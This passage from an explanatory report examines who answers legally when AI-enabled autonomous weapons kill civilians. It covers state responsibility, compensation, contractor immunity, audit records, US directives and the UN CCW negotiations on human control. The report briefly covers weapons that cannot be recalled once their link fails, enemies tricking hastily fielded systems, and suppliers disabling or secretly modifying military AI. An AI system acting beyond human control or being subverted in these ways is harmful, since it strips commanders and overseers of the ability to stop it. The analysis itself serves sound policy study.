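Kunduz also involved a planning failure. After the attack, commanders began having the no-strike list loaded onto aircraft before take-off. Before then, someone must have accepted that a gunship might fly without it, which is much like leaving one of the brigade's seven limits unset. The public findings do not identify that person.

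The Kabul strike fits poorly with Heller's argument that decisions made away from the pressure of combat are harder to excuse. The people responsible watched Ahmadi's car for hours, but the Pentagon still excused them. They were under pressure, though, because a bomb at the airport had killed 13 American service members three days earlier.

Three famous cases from one country cannot show how armies in general treat such mistakes. But if the brigade commander escapes punishment for the strike on the truck, the reason may have little to do with the munition.

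### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for an attack even if no officer is guilty of a crime. *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence* (Zigane, 2026) sets out the two conditions. The conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. The first condition is easy to meet for regular forces, because an army is part of the state. Soldiers launched the brigade's munitions, so the strike is an act of the state regardless of how the software chose the truck.

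It is harder to hold a state responsible if it supplies autonomous weapons to an armed group. The ICJ requires the state to have had effective control over the group's unlawful acts, while the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted a looser test of "overall control", which a state can meet by, for example, helping to plan or coordinate operations. Zigane prefers the looser test for AI weapons because opaque software makes it very difficult to prove that a state directed a particular breach.

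Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and a party that breaks the rules "shall, if the case demands, be liable to pay compensation". The United States never ratified the protocol, but a 1907 Hague convention binds it to a very similar rule.

The second condition excludes many mistakes. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, separates malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, from errors, which are unforeseeable software failures. She accepts that no individual is criminally liable for either, and relies on state responsibility to cover the remaining violations. But a state is responsible only if there was a violation, so an error that nobody could have foreseen may leave the state as blameless in law as the commander.

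Even after a breach, victims rarely obtain compensation. At Kunduz, the American commander concluded that some of his personnel had broken the law of war, which would normally oblige the United States to make reparation. The relatives received condolence payments instead. Drop Site News' *Kabul Drone Strike Survivors Give First Interview in the U.S* explains that such Pentagon payments are not legal compensation or an admission of fault. Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021) describes them as discretionary, so a family that receives nothing has no claim to enforce.

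One obstacle to compensation is that the claim usually belongs to the victims' government. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation under the law of war "depersonalized" because the law treats an injury to a person as an injury to that person's state. He contrasts this with investment law, which lets the injured party bring the claim and receive the money. A foreign investor may then be able to sue over a seized factory when the family of someone killed in an attack cannot sue over the death.

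The victims' government may be unwilling or unable to bring a claim. The Taliban had taken Kabul two weeks before the strike on Ahmadi's car, and Washington did not recognise them as Afghanistan's government. Even a willing government needs a court with jurisdiction, and the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form. Iran did reach a settlement, eight years after Flight 655 was shot down. The victims' families received, on average, more than 30 times the highest reported payment at Kunduz, probably more because Iran sued than because of any difference between the victims.

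Every state owes it to all others to follow the basic rules of the law of war, so any state may demand that a breach stop and may respond with measures such as suspending arms exports. But Zigane finds that governments hold back because of alliances, military ties and the arms trade.

National courts offer little more. According to *Collateral Damages*, an article on payments in asymmetric wars, the US military compensates foreign civilians mainly through the Foreign Claims Act, which covers losses such as those from car accidents. The text of the act on OpenJurist excludes claims arising directly or indirectly from American forces' acts in combat, with a narrow exception. An Afghan could therefore have a claim if hit by an American lorry on a supply run, but not if hit by an American missile. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that the policy considerations behind states' near-total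 immunity from such lawsuits do not justify it.

### Does military discipline leave a gap?

James Kraska of the US Naval War College argues that autonomous weapons leave no accountability gap, because a commander is directly and individually accountable for every weapon the command uses. Regardless of how the weapon selected its target, the commander answers to military and civilian superiors, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions.

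The argument relies on a broader duty than the criminal doctrine of command responsibility. West explains that a unit commander is professionally answerable for training, organisation, equipment, morale and discipline, as well as for carrying out the mission. Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy relieves her of command because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

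Disciplinary action suits the brigade commander who approved the targeting rules without opening the test report. A superior has to prove only that the commander neglected part of the job, not that the commander wanted to kill civilians or foresaw their deaths. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I describes failing to seek precise information as culpable negligence that deserves at least disciplinary punishment.

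Kunduz gives Kraska some support, since commanders disciplined a general and several other officers without charging anyone with a crime. Even a written reprimand can block promotion or end a career. The *Vincennes* is stronger evidence against him than it first appears, because navies are known for being strict with captains, yet nobody aboard was publicly punished for 290 deaths. After Kabul, senior officers had the same disciplinary powers and imposed no penalty.

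These cases are consistent with Kraska's view of who can be called to account, since superiors could have acted each time. But he has shown only that somebody can be disciplined, not that anyone will be.

The system also creates a conflict of interest. General John Campbell commanded American forces in Afghanistan when the gunship hit the hospital. He ordered the investigation, approved its findings and decided the penalties for 12 of the 16 people. The investigators came from outside Afghanistan, which helped, but they reported to a commander whose own procedures were in question. MSF asked for an independent inquiry but did not get one.

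Discipline is also a matter between officers and their superiors. The Pentagon withheld the names of those it punished for the Kunduz attack, so relatives could not learn who had made which mistake. Texas Public Radio reported that MSF called the penalties "out of proportion" to the destruction and doubted that they would deter anyone. Removing the brigade commander might make the next commander read the test report, but it would not compensate the victims' families.

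### Paying without finding fault

Crootof proposes separating payment from guilt. In 2016 she introduced the idea of "war torts", borrowing from tort law, the part of domestic law under which people pay for injuries they cause. A state would be strictly liable for serious violations by its autonomous weapons, so it would have to pay even if nobody had been careless. Her 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, extends the proposal to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

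Domestic law already holds people liable for harm from some lawful but dangerous activities, even when they were not careless. Someone who keeps a tiger may have to pay for a mauling even if the cage was sound. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons belong in the same class because they are built to destroy and no one can fully predict what they will do. It would also be very hard for a victim to prove which programmer, tester or officer had been careless.

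Strict liability also gives states a reason to use a dangerous weapon less often. A careful state pays no compensation under a negligence rule, however many times it launches the weapon, but under strict liability each launch adds to the compensation it can expect to pay. It therefore has to consider whether each launch is worth it.

The size of that incentive depends on the payments. Suppose every vehicle on the brigade's road carries two civilians, a munition that hits a vehicle kills both, and the state pays $200,000 for each death, slightly less than the Iran Air average. At the error rates used earlier, compensation would average $80,000 per launch on the quiet road and $1.6 million on the busy one. At $6,000 a death, the highest reported payment at Kunduz, those averages would be $2,400 and $48,000. A defence ministry would notice the costs at the higher rate but could easily ignore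 those at the lower rate.

Under the narrower 2016 version, a state would pay only for mistakes made by autonomous weapons. If those weapons misidentify fewer civilians than human soldiers do, this could push the state towards using soldiers, who would kill more civilians. The 2022 version avoids this by covering all weapons, but states would have to accept much broader liability.

Crootof thinks states might accept war torts because they dislike admitting guilt more than paying. The United States offered money to the families of Flight 655 within days, while rejecting accusations of a crime. She also warns that without war torts, public anger will push courts to stretch criminal law to cover accidents. Her first argument has better evidence. After Kunduz, more than 550,000 people signed a petition for an independent inquiry, but no court stretched criminal law in response.

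Victims would also need somewhere to file claims. Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* proposes a permanent institution through which civilians harmed in any armed conflict could seek compensation. In 2016 Crootof suggested letting independent representatives sue states on victims' behalf, because governments have political reasons to stay silent and few families can afford to sue a foreign state.

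A state could start by compensating victims from its own budget instead of negotiating a treaty. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, point out that for 80 years American law has provided compensation for civilian contractors injured or killed in war. They would extend a similar scheme to any civilian harmed by a state's military operations, whether lawful or not. If a contractor and a villager died in the same mistaken American strike, both families could then claim compensation.

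One objection is that a rich state could treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) considers a no-fault scheme and rejects it as a substitute for accountability, because payment alone does not establish that anyone did wrong. That reasoning is right about the commander who ignored the test report, but it has less force for an error that nobody could have foreseen, since a finding of wrongdoing would be false. No-fault payment should therefore supplement discipline and criminal law, and a state that has paid should still have to investigate.

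### Can victims sue the manufacturer?

The developer chose the brigade munition's target profile and measured its errors, so it seems natural to make the developer pay for a bad design. Tort law does not require the guilty mind that a war crime does, as the law blog Rethinking SLIC notes. A victim could argue that the developer was negligent, for example because it never tested the software on civilian trucks, or bring a product liability claim that the munition was defective.

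US courts have largely closed this route. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter argued that its escape hatch was badly designed. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Relatives of the Iran Air passengers sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected all the claims because the attack took place in combat.

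Even without this immunity, a defect would be hard to prove. If the developer promised that the munition would wrongly flag no more than 2% of civilian vehicles, a munition that flagged 2% worked as promised. The developer could attribute the harm to the commander's choice of a crowded road. Palantir took a similar position after the school strike in Minab, saying that the data were not its responsibility.

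Another difficulty is the time between a weapon's design and its use. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post notes that 35 years passed between the start of work on Israel's Arrow missile-defence system and its first operational use. Engineers may have retired before their design kills anyone, though the company and its records may survive. The article argues that the state should answer first, and only then the manufacturer and soldiers.

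Manufacturers would also build the risk of lawsuits into their prices, so the government would pay much of the cost. But a developer that expects to pay for mistakes still has a reason to find them early. The best target for liability is a developer that conceals a known danger. The *Boyle* defence does not protect such a company. An army that relied on false test results when it bought munitions could also sue for its own losses, even if the victims' claims failed.

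### The records an investigator needs

Investigators at Kunduz interviewed more than 65 people and compiled over 3,000 pages of evidence. They could ask the gunship's crew what they had believed they were shooting at. Investigators can't question a munition this way, so its makers and users have to create the evidence in advance.

The record should show who set each of the seven limits, when, and to what value, and which limits stayed at the developer's default. Investigators also need to know which test results the commander opened, because a report on file proves only that the commander could have read it. They need the exact software version, since an update can change the error rate. They also need the images and other sensor data from the strike, with the confidence score that led the munition to attack.

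Filler argues that such an audit trail can make a commander's accountability clearer. People under stress also make decisions that others cannot easily reconstruct, while software can record the information it used and the options it rejected. But the log is only evidence, and someone with authority still has to use it to hold anyone to account. Filler supports tamper-resistant logs and says that accepted risks, design trade-offs and operational shortcuts must be attributable to identifiable people.

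Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, proposes that legal, technical and operational authorities each sign a system's review before the system enters service. Identifiable people or teams would be responsible for every stage, from data collection to use in the field, and the system's own records would list them. That would meet much of Filler's demand.

A loitering munition destroys its own sensor data when it hits. It can transmit images before impact if it has a link, but the brigade's munition had lost its link. A crash-proof memory would add weight and cost to a weapon that armies want to be cheap. Someone would also have to recover the memory, perhaps from enemy territory, and the enemy might find it first and learn how the munition picks its targets.

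Losing the sensor data weakens a case against the developer more than one against the commander, because much of the evidence about the commander would survive at headquarters. Engineers could run the same software on similar trucks in similar light, but this would show only that the suspected error was possible. Jamming, a decoy or a damaged sensor might also explain the strike.

An army should not benefit from using weapons that leave no evidence. If a state could have kept planning records and did not, a court or commission could assume that the missing records would have counted against it. No-fault payment would avoid most of these difficulties, because the relatives would only have to prove whose munition it was and that the people in the truck were civilians.

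### What the truck's victims would receive

The remedies have different results for the brigade commander and the victims' families. In the table, "no-fault payment" means a scheme that also covers lawful attacks. No state has adopted such a scheme yet.

| What happened | Reparation from the state | Discipline for the commander | No-fault payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander knew the error rate and chose the busy road | Probably owed | Depends on how much the river crossing mattered | Yes |
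| The commander chose the busy road without reading the report | Probably owed | Clearly justified | Yes |
| The developer hid the results on civilian trucks | Uncertain | Not justified if the commander asked | Yes |
| Steel pipes in low sun caused an unforeseeable error on the quiet road | Probably not owed | Not justified | Yes |

In the case of the unread report, existing law and discipline would be enough in principle. The state probably broke its duty to verify targets, and a superior has good grounds to remove the commander. But the relatives would still need their government to bring a claim and the army to release its records, and given the three American cases, they have little reason to expect a large payment.

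If the developer hid the results, the state could say that its officers had reasonably relied on a private company's report. Whether that defence succeeded would depend partly on whether the official who approved the munition, who is also part of the state, had asked what the tests covered. The army could pursue the developer, but it would keep any money it won unless a law or settlement passed the money on to the families.

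After the unforeseeable error, the relatives can hope only for a condolence payment under present law, and the army would decide the amount. The same is true for the surviving relatives of the family in the open truck at noon, whose deaths left a gap in moral responsibility. A no-fault scheme would pay both sets of relatives without anyone having to pretend that the commander was guilty.

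## What do military policy and the United Nations talks say about who answers?

Governments have begun to set out how much a person must decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, but they have written much less about who answers if it kills the wrong people. The brigade commander, who approved the targeting rules at headquarters and never saw the truck, is a test case for their texts.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

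The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. The phrase does not specify when they must exercise that judgment or whether they have to see the target.

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain that the United States deliberately left "appropriate" vague. In its view, the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon, the mission and even the function within a weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition over a city.

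Mako and Al-Thani also think the directive requires people to remain able to override the weapon. If so, the brigade's munitions stopped complying when the link dropped. But they were still inside the marked area and within the three hours, where the 2023 text appears to let them continue. The commander therefore has a good case that judgement exercised before launch was enough. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, told reporters in 2023 that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

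The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. That covers both the planning commander and the launching officer, but it doesn't settle which of them answers if each took care over their own part and the strike still went wrong. It is more useful against the commander who used some judgement in approving the rules but took little care and never opened the test report.

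Such a flexible standard is hard to enforce. After a bad strike, the commander can say that three hours over a rural road was appropriate, and investigators have no set time limit to judge that claim against. A rule against launching over public roads when the enemy is likely to jam the link would be easier to apply, but it would forbid some launches that most people would think reasonable.

The directive covers weapons, which leaves out much of the software that proposes targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under that approach, Maven might have had to pass the directive's reviews, though reviewers might not have discovered that a database still listed a school in Minab as a military site.

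### When software starts the attack

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to strike, but did not announce it. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in a June report that NDTV republished. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but a new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

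A requirement for human monitoring would be stricter for the brigade than the directive is, because someone would have to watch the munitions after launch, which is impossible once a munition loses its link. A completely autonomous system would not need anyone to monitor it.

An appendix says that, whatever automated tools they use, "commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" of targeting in their areas. They are also responsible for compliance with the law of war. This is the clearest American text discussed here on who answers for strikes, and it plainly includes a commander who never sees them. But it fits awkwardly with the new chapter. If software starts an attack, the commander may have decided its timing only by allowing attacks between two and five in the afternoon, and can reasonably be asked to explain those hours but not why the software started the attack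 at 3:42.

Like Army Regulation 600-20, the appendix applies equally to a commander who read the test report and one who didn't.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. These assurances concern the present, so they don't strictly contradict the new chapter, which is about the future.

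But they are less reassuring than they sound. The official's statement is true only if the Phalanx gun, which can select its own targets, doesn't count as AI. The official also didn't say which decisions are critical. Approving the brigade's targeting rules would presumably be one of them. In that case, a human was in the loop even though no human looked at the truck.

The doctrine itself warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

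### The update due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The Pentagon must then review the directive every year.

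The memorandum deals more with outsiders interfering in military decisions than with who answers for a strike. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that American forces depend on. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A system respects the chain of command in this sense if it obeys officers instead of its supplier, as the brigade's munition did even when it hit the truck.

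The memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting the privacy and civil liberties of Americans. These obligations have little to do with strikes. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States, so the families of people killed in a strike could not rely on it.

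The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. The brigade's munitions met that definition until the link dropped. The requirement may be stricter than the White House intended. Read literally, it would rule out AI munitions designed to work without a link, which is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's demand for rapid deployment.

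The update could resolve this, but it was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The public cannot yet know whether any new version includes more about commanders.

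The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by October 2027. The mission she quotes is largely to build and sustain uncrewed forces. If other commanders use those forces, investigators may have one more headquarters to question when a strike goes wrong.

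A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rushed update could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Much of his argument is about American power. He argues that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to American forces, and that an enemy could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such deaths.

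One of Gallego's six questions was whether the Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare had anyone dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He asked this after Central Command's team for that work had shrunk to one person. His other questions covered friendly fire, enemy manipulation and what allies had been told. He did not ask who would answer if the safeguards failed.

### Australian and British commanders

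Australia's defence department published a policy in March 2026 that requires the use of AI to be lawful, follow the department's values-based principles and have controls in proportion to the risk. The policy also commits Australia to legal reviews of new weapons. It does not include a procedure for commanders to decide whether a particular use of AI meets these requirements.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes what that could mean in practice. An Australian officer in a coalition headquarters receives a target from an ally's AI model and has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. People the officer has never met have spent 16 hours watching the target. The officer asks the legal adviser whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, but published Australian doctrine does not cover the question.

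A similar problem could arise if an American commander approved the targeting rules and an Australian captain launched the munitions. The two officers answer to different governments, and Australia has ratified Additional Protocol I while the United States has not. The Australian captain could not defend an unlawful launch by saying that the rules met Pentagon requirements.

The Cove article suggests procedures that units could try without waiting for new doctrine. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising the strike. In another, the legal adviser ends by asking what the commander would want to know if there were ten more seconds. A planning commander usually has hours, and so has little excuse for not going through the seven limits in the same way. The article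 also recommends a review after every AI-derived strike that records the model, its confidence and how people checked the target. This record would give investigators much of what they need, though they would still have to decide who was at fault.

Britain's rules for military AI, issued in November 2024, call for "appropriate human oversight". In its wider policy, Britain promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Oversight suggests watching the weapon, which the brigade commander did not do. "Context-appropriate" could be read to mean that careful planning was enough, and British diplomats have argued for something close to that at Geneva. NATO's principles also state that "clear human responsibility shall apply", but they do not specify who is responsible.

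### Why diplomats argued about "control"

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result would be a treaty.

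The experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". More than 70 states wanted a binding standard of this kind, according to Mako and Al-Thani. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

The American delegation argued that the law of war already requires human judgement where it matters, in identifying targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. It added that a fixed standard of control might suit one weapon and not another, and could put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored it. The delegation also worried that focusing on technical control of the machine would distract from the people who have to answer for its use.

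Critics tend to underrate that last argument. A fence, a timer or a software limit can be called a control, but only a person can act in good faith or take care, so the American wording directs investigators towards somebody's conduct. The commander who left the report unread may have acted in good faith but could hardly claim to have taken care. The wording is weaker as protection for civilians, because a commander can think hard, mean well and still launch a weapon that nobody can restrain.

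During the final session, which began on 31 August, in den Bosch proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Delegations discussed this for much of an afternoon, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel supported the change because the original order could suggest that someone must supervise the weapon throughout. It said that people can instead exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one kind of control an army may need.

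Others noticed that "human" no longer applied to "control". In a statement published as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked states to apply "human" to both words. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the draft made clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control.

The group kept the new order in the report it adopted by consensus on 4 September, after the chair had suggested stopping the clock so that delegates could finish that night. In den Bosch presented the result to states the following week and described a requirement for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

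### Would the brigade commander comply?

The experts' text applies to the brigade's munitions. It appears to exclude weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", which in den Bosch explained as a group that the personnel themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. The brigade commander had a particular enemy force in mind, but the rules allowed attacks on any armoured vehicle in the area, and the munition identified which objects were armoured vehicles.

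Few delegations argued that a commander must see the strike. Canada said that people could act before or during an attack and control the weapon directly or indirectly. Singapore objected to wording that would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, because no one can intervene usefully in the few seconds before an incoming missile arrives. Even the ICRC said that the law does not necessarily demand direct control of the weapon, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a particular attack.

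Bangladesh was more worried, warning that allowing people to exercise control "indirectly" could make their involvement merely remote or procedural. That description fits a commander who signs rules the staff have copied from software, but not one who has read the test report and had someone count the traffic.

Hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said on the record that paragraph 36(d) still allows a weapon to act autonomously within mission limits that a human has authorised beforehand, and that the text does not require constant human control. No other delegation asked to speak before the chair suspended the meeting. Their silence doesn't mean they agreed, but Türkiye's reading is close to what Canada and Israel had said earlier in the week.

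Paragraph 36 of the July draft also listed practical measures. According to Docherty's summary, these included limits on the type of target, time, space, scale and number of engagements. Only a human could change the targets or mission limits, and people had to be able to deactivate the weapon. The chair then dropped the limit on the number of engagements, and the ICRC was among those asking him to restore it. Docherty's summary does not mention the required confidence or what the weapon should do if its link fails, which was the limit that mattered most after the brigade's launch.

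The duty to be able to deactivate the weapon is the hardest one for the brigade to meet. Its munitions had a radio link, so people could have recalled them at first, but not by the time one of them found the truck. A commander who expected jamming and ordered no response to it would have trouble claiming to have kept that ability. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna, would have failed this requirement from the start unless it could be disabled some other way.

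Delegations also disagreed about how binding the measures were. Canada said the measures were not a cumulative set of obligations, while the ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon. Under Canada's reading, the brigade commander could give up the means of recalling the weapon if other limits were tight enough.

### A "responsible chain of command"

The December draft also said that states should operate these weapons under a "responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations. The 3 September version had a similar phrase with "human" added, which Armenia welcomed in that day's debate, according to a United Nations transcript. Campaigners did not include the phrase in their list of deletions after the session, so it probably remained in the adopted report.

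A chain of command, however, is a group of people. In the brigade, the human who assessed the law could have been the commander, a member of staff, the lawyer or the captain. Additional Protocol I uses similar language when it describes armed forces as under a command responsible for the conduct of its subordinates. That wording helps distinguish an organised army, which can discipline its members, from people who merely carry guns. The phrase in the experts' text similarly rules out weapons that nobody is in charge of, but it doesn't help a court choose between the commander and the captain.

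The March draft also said that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, welcomed this but insisted that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. Panama argued similarly in September that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible for a war crime. Britain was wary of tying responsibility to a single point in a weapon's life, because other forms of governance also help an army obey the law. Britain is right about how armies work, but its approach would leave investigators to find the responsible person among everyone involved from testing to launch.

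The report adopted in September contains measures on responsibility and accountability, but several deletions will make responsibility harder to trace. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, which takes some attention away from the developer. It also drops the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In den Bosch says the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, which would help a commander before launch more than an investigator afterwards.

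According to a Lieber Institute commentary, the report does little more than restate the existing law of war. If so, the brigade commander's position is much the same as before. A commander who checked the weapon and the road has probably met the existing duties of anyone who plans an attack, while one who didn't has breached them.

### What the Red Cross and campaigners wanted to add

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC said it could hardly imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces,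 armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

The second addition would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a hotel or a borrowed bus, these objects seldom stop being lawful targets between launch and strike. An earlier draft included this limit, but the July draft didn't.

Neither addition would have stopped the brigade, whose rules allowed attacks only on armoured vehicles. But the ban on targeting people would have forbidden the test near Bakhmut, where the drones searched for people. The second rule would have forbidden the attack in Zaporizhzhia, since a petrol station can be a military objective only because of how it is used.

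These rules would also make it easier to establish who broke them. To show that somebody broke a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, an investigator would need only the target profile and the name of the person who approved its use, whereas showing that the brigade's planning was unlawful takes error rates, traffic counts and evidence of what the staff knew. Supporters of the ICRC's proposals could make more of this practical advantage, since most of the argument about the proposals concerns the victims. A breach would be a war crime only if states made it one.

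Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and Stop Killer Robots would ban any that humans cannot meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch asked for references to human rights law as well, which would matter if police used such weapons. Before the November conference, the two groups and Amnesty International called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

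### Two more years

The experts had left the next step to a review conference, which the convention's members hold every five years. Support for a treaty had grown by then. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to begin them.

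The conference closed early on 21 November without agreeing to that. Instead, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The experts can recommend whether it should be legally binding. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Russia had told states in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons.

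Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity. Both have a point. The new mandate is to develop an instrument rather than just discuss one, but the consensus rule has not changed. Türkiye, for example, said in September that it did not want the experts' work to lead to a binding instrument, and its objection alone could block one under this convention.

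A binding protocol might not settle who answers for a strike. If states turned the September text into a treaty unchanged, they would have to ensure human judgement somewhere in the chain of command, and a state that failed to do so would itself be responsible. To make an individual answer, they could require each army to record, for every launch, the name of the officer who approves the targeting rules. The brigade commander would then have to explain the choice of road, but the relatives would hear the explanation only if the protocol also required the army to release it.
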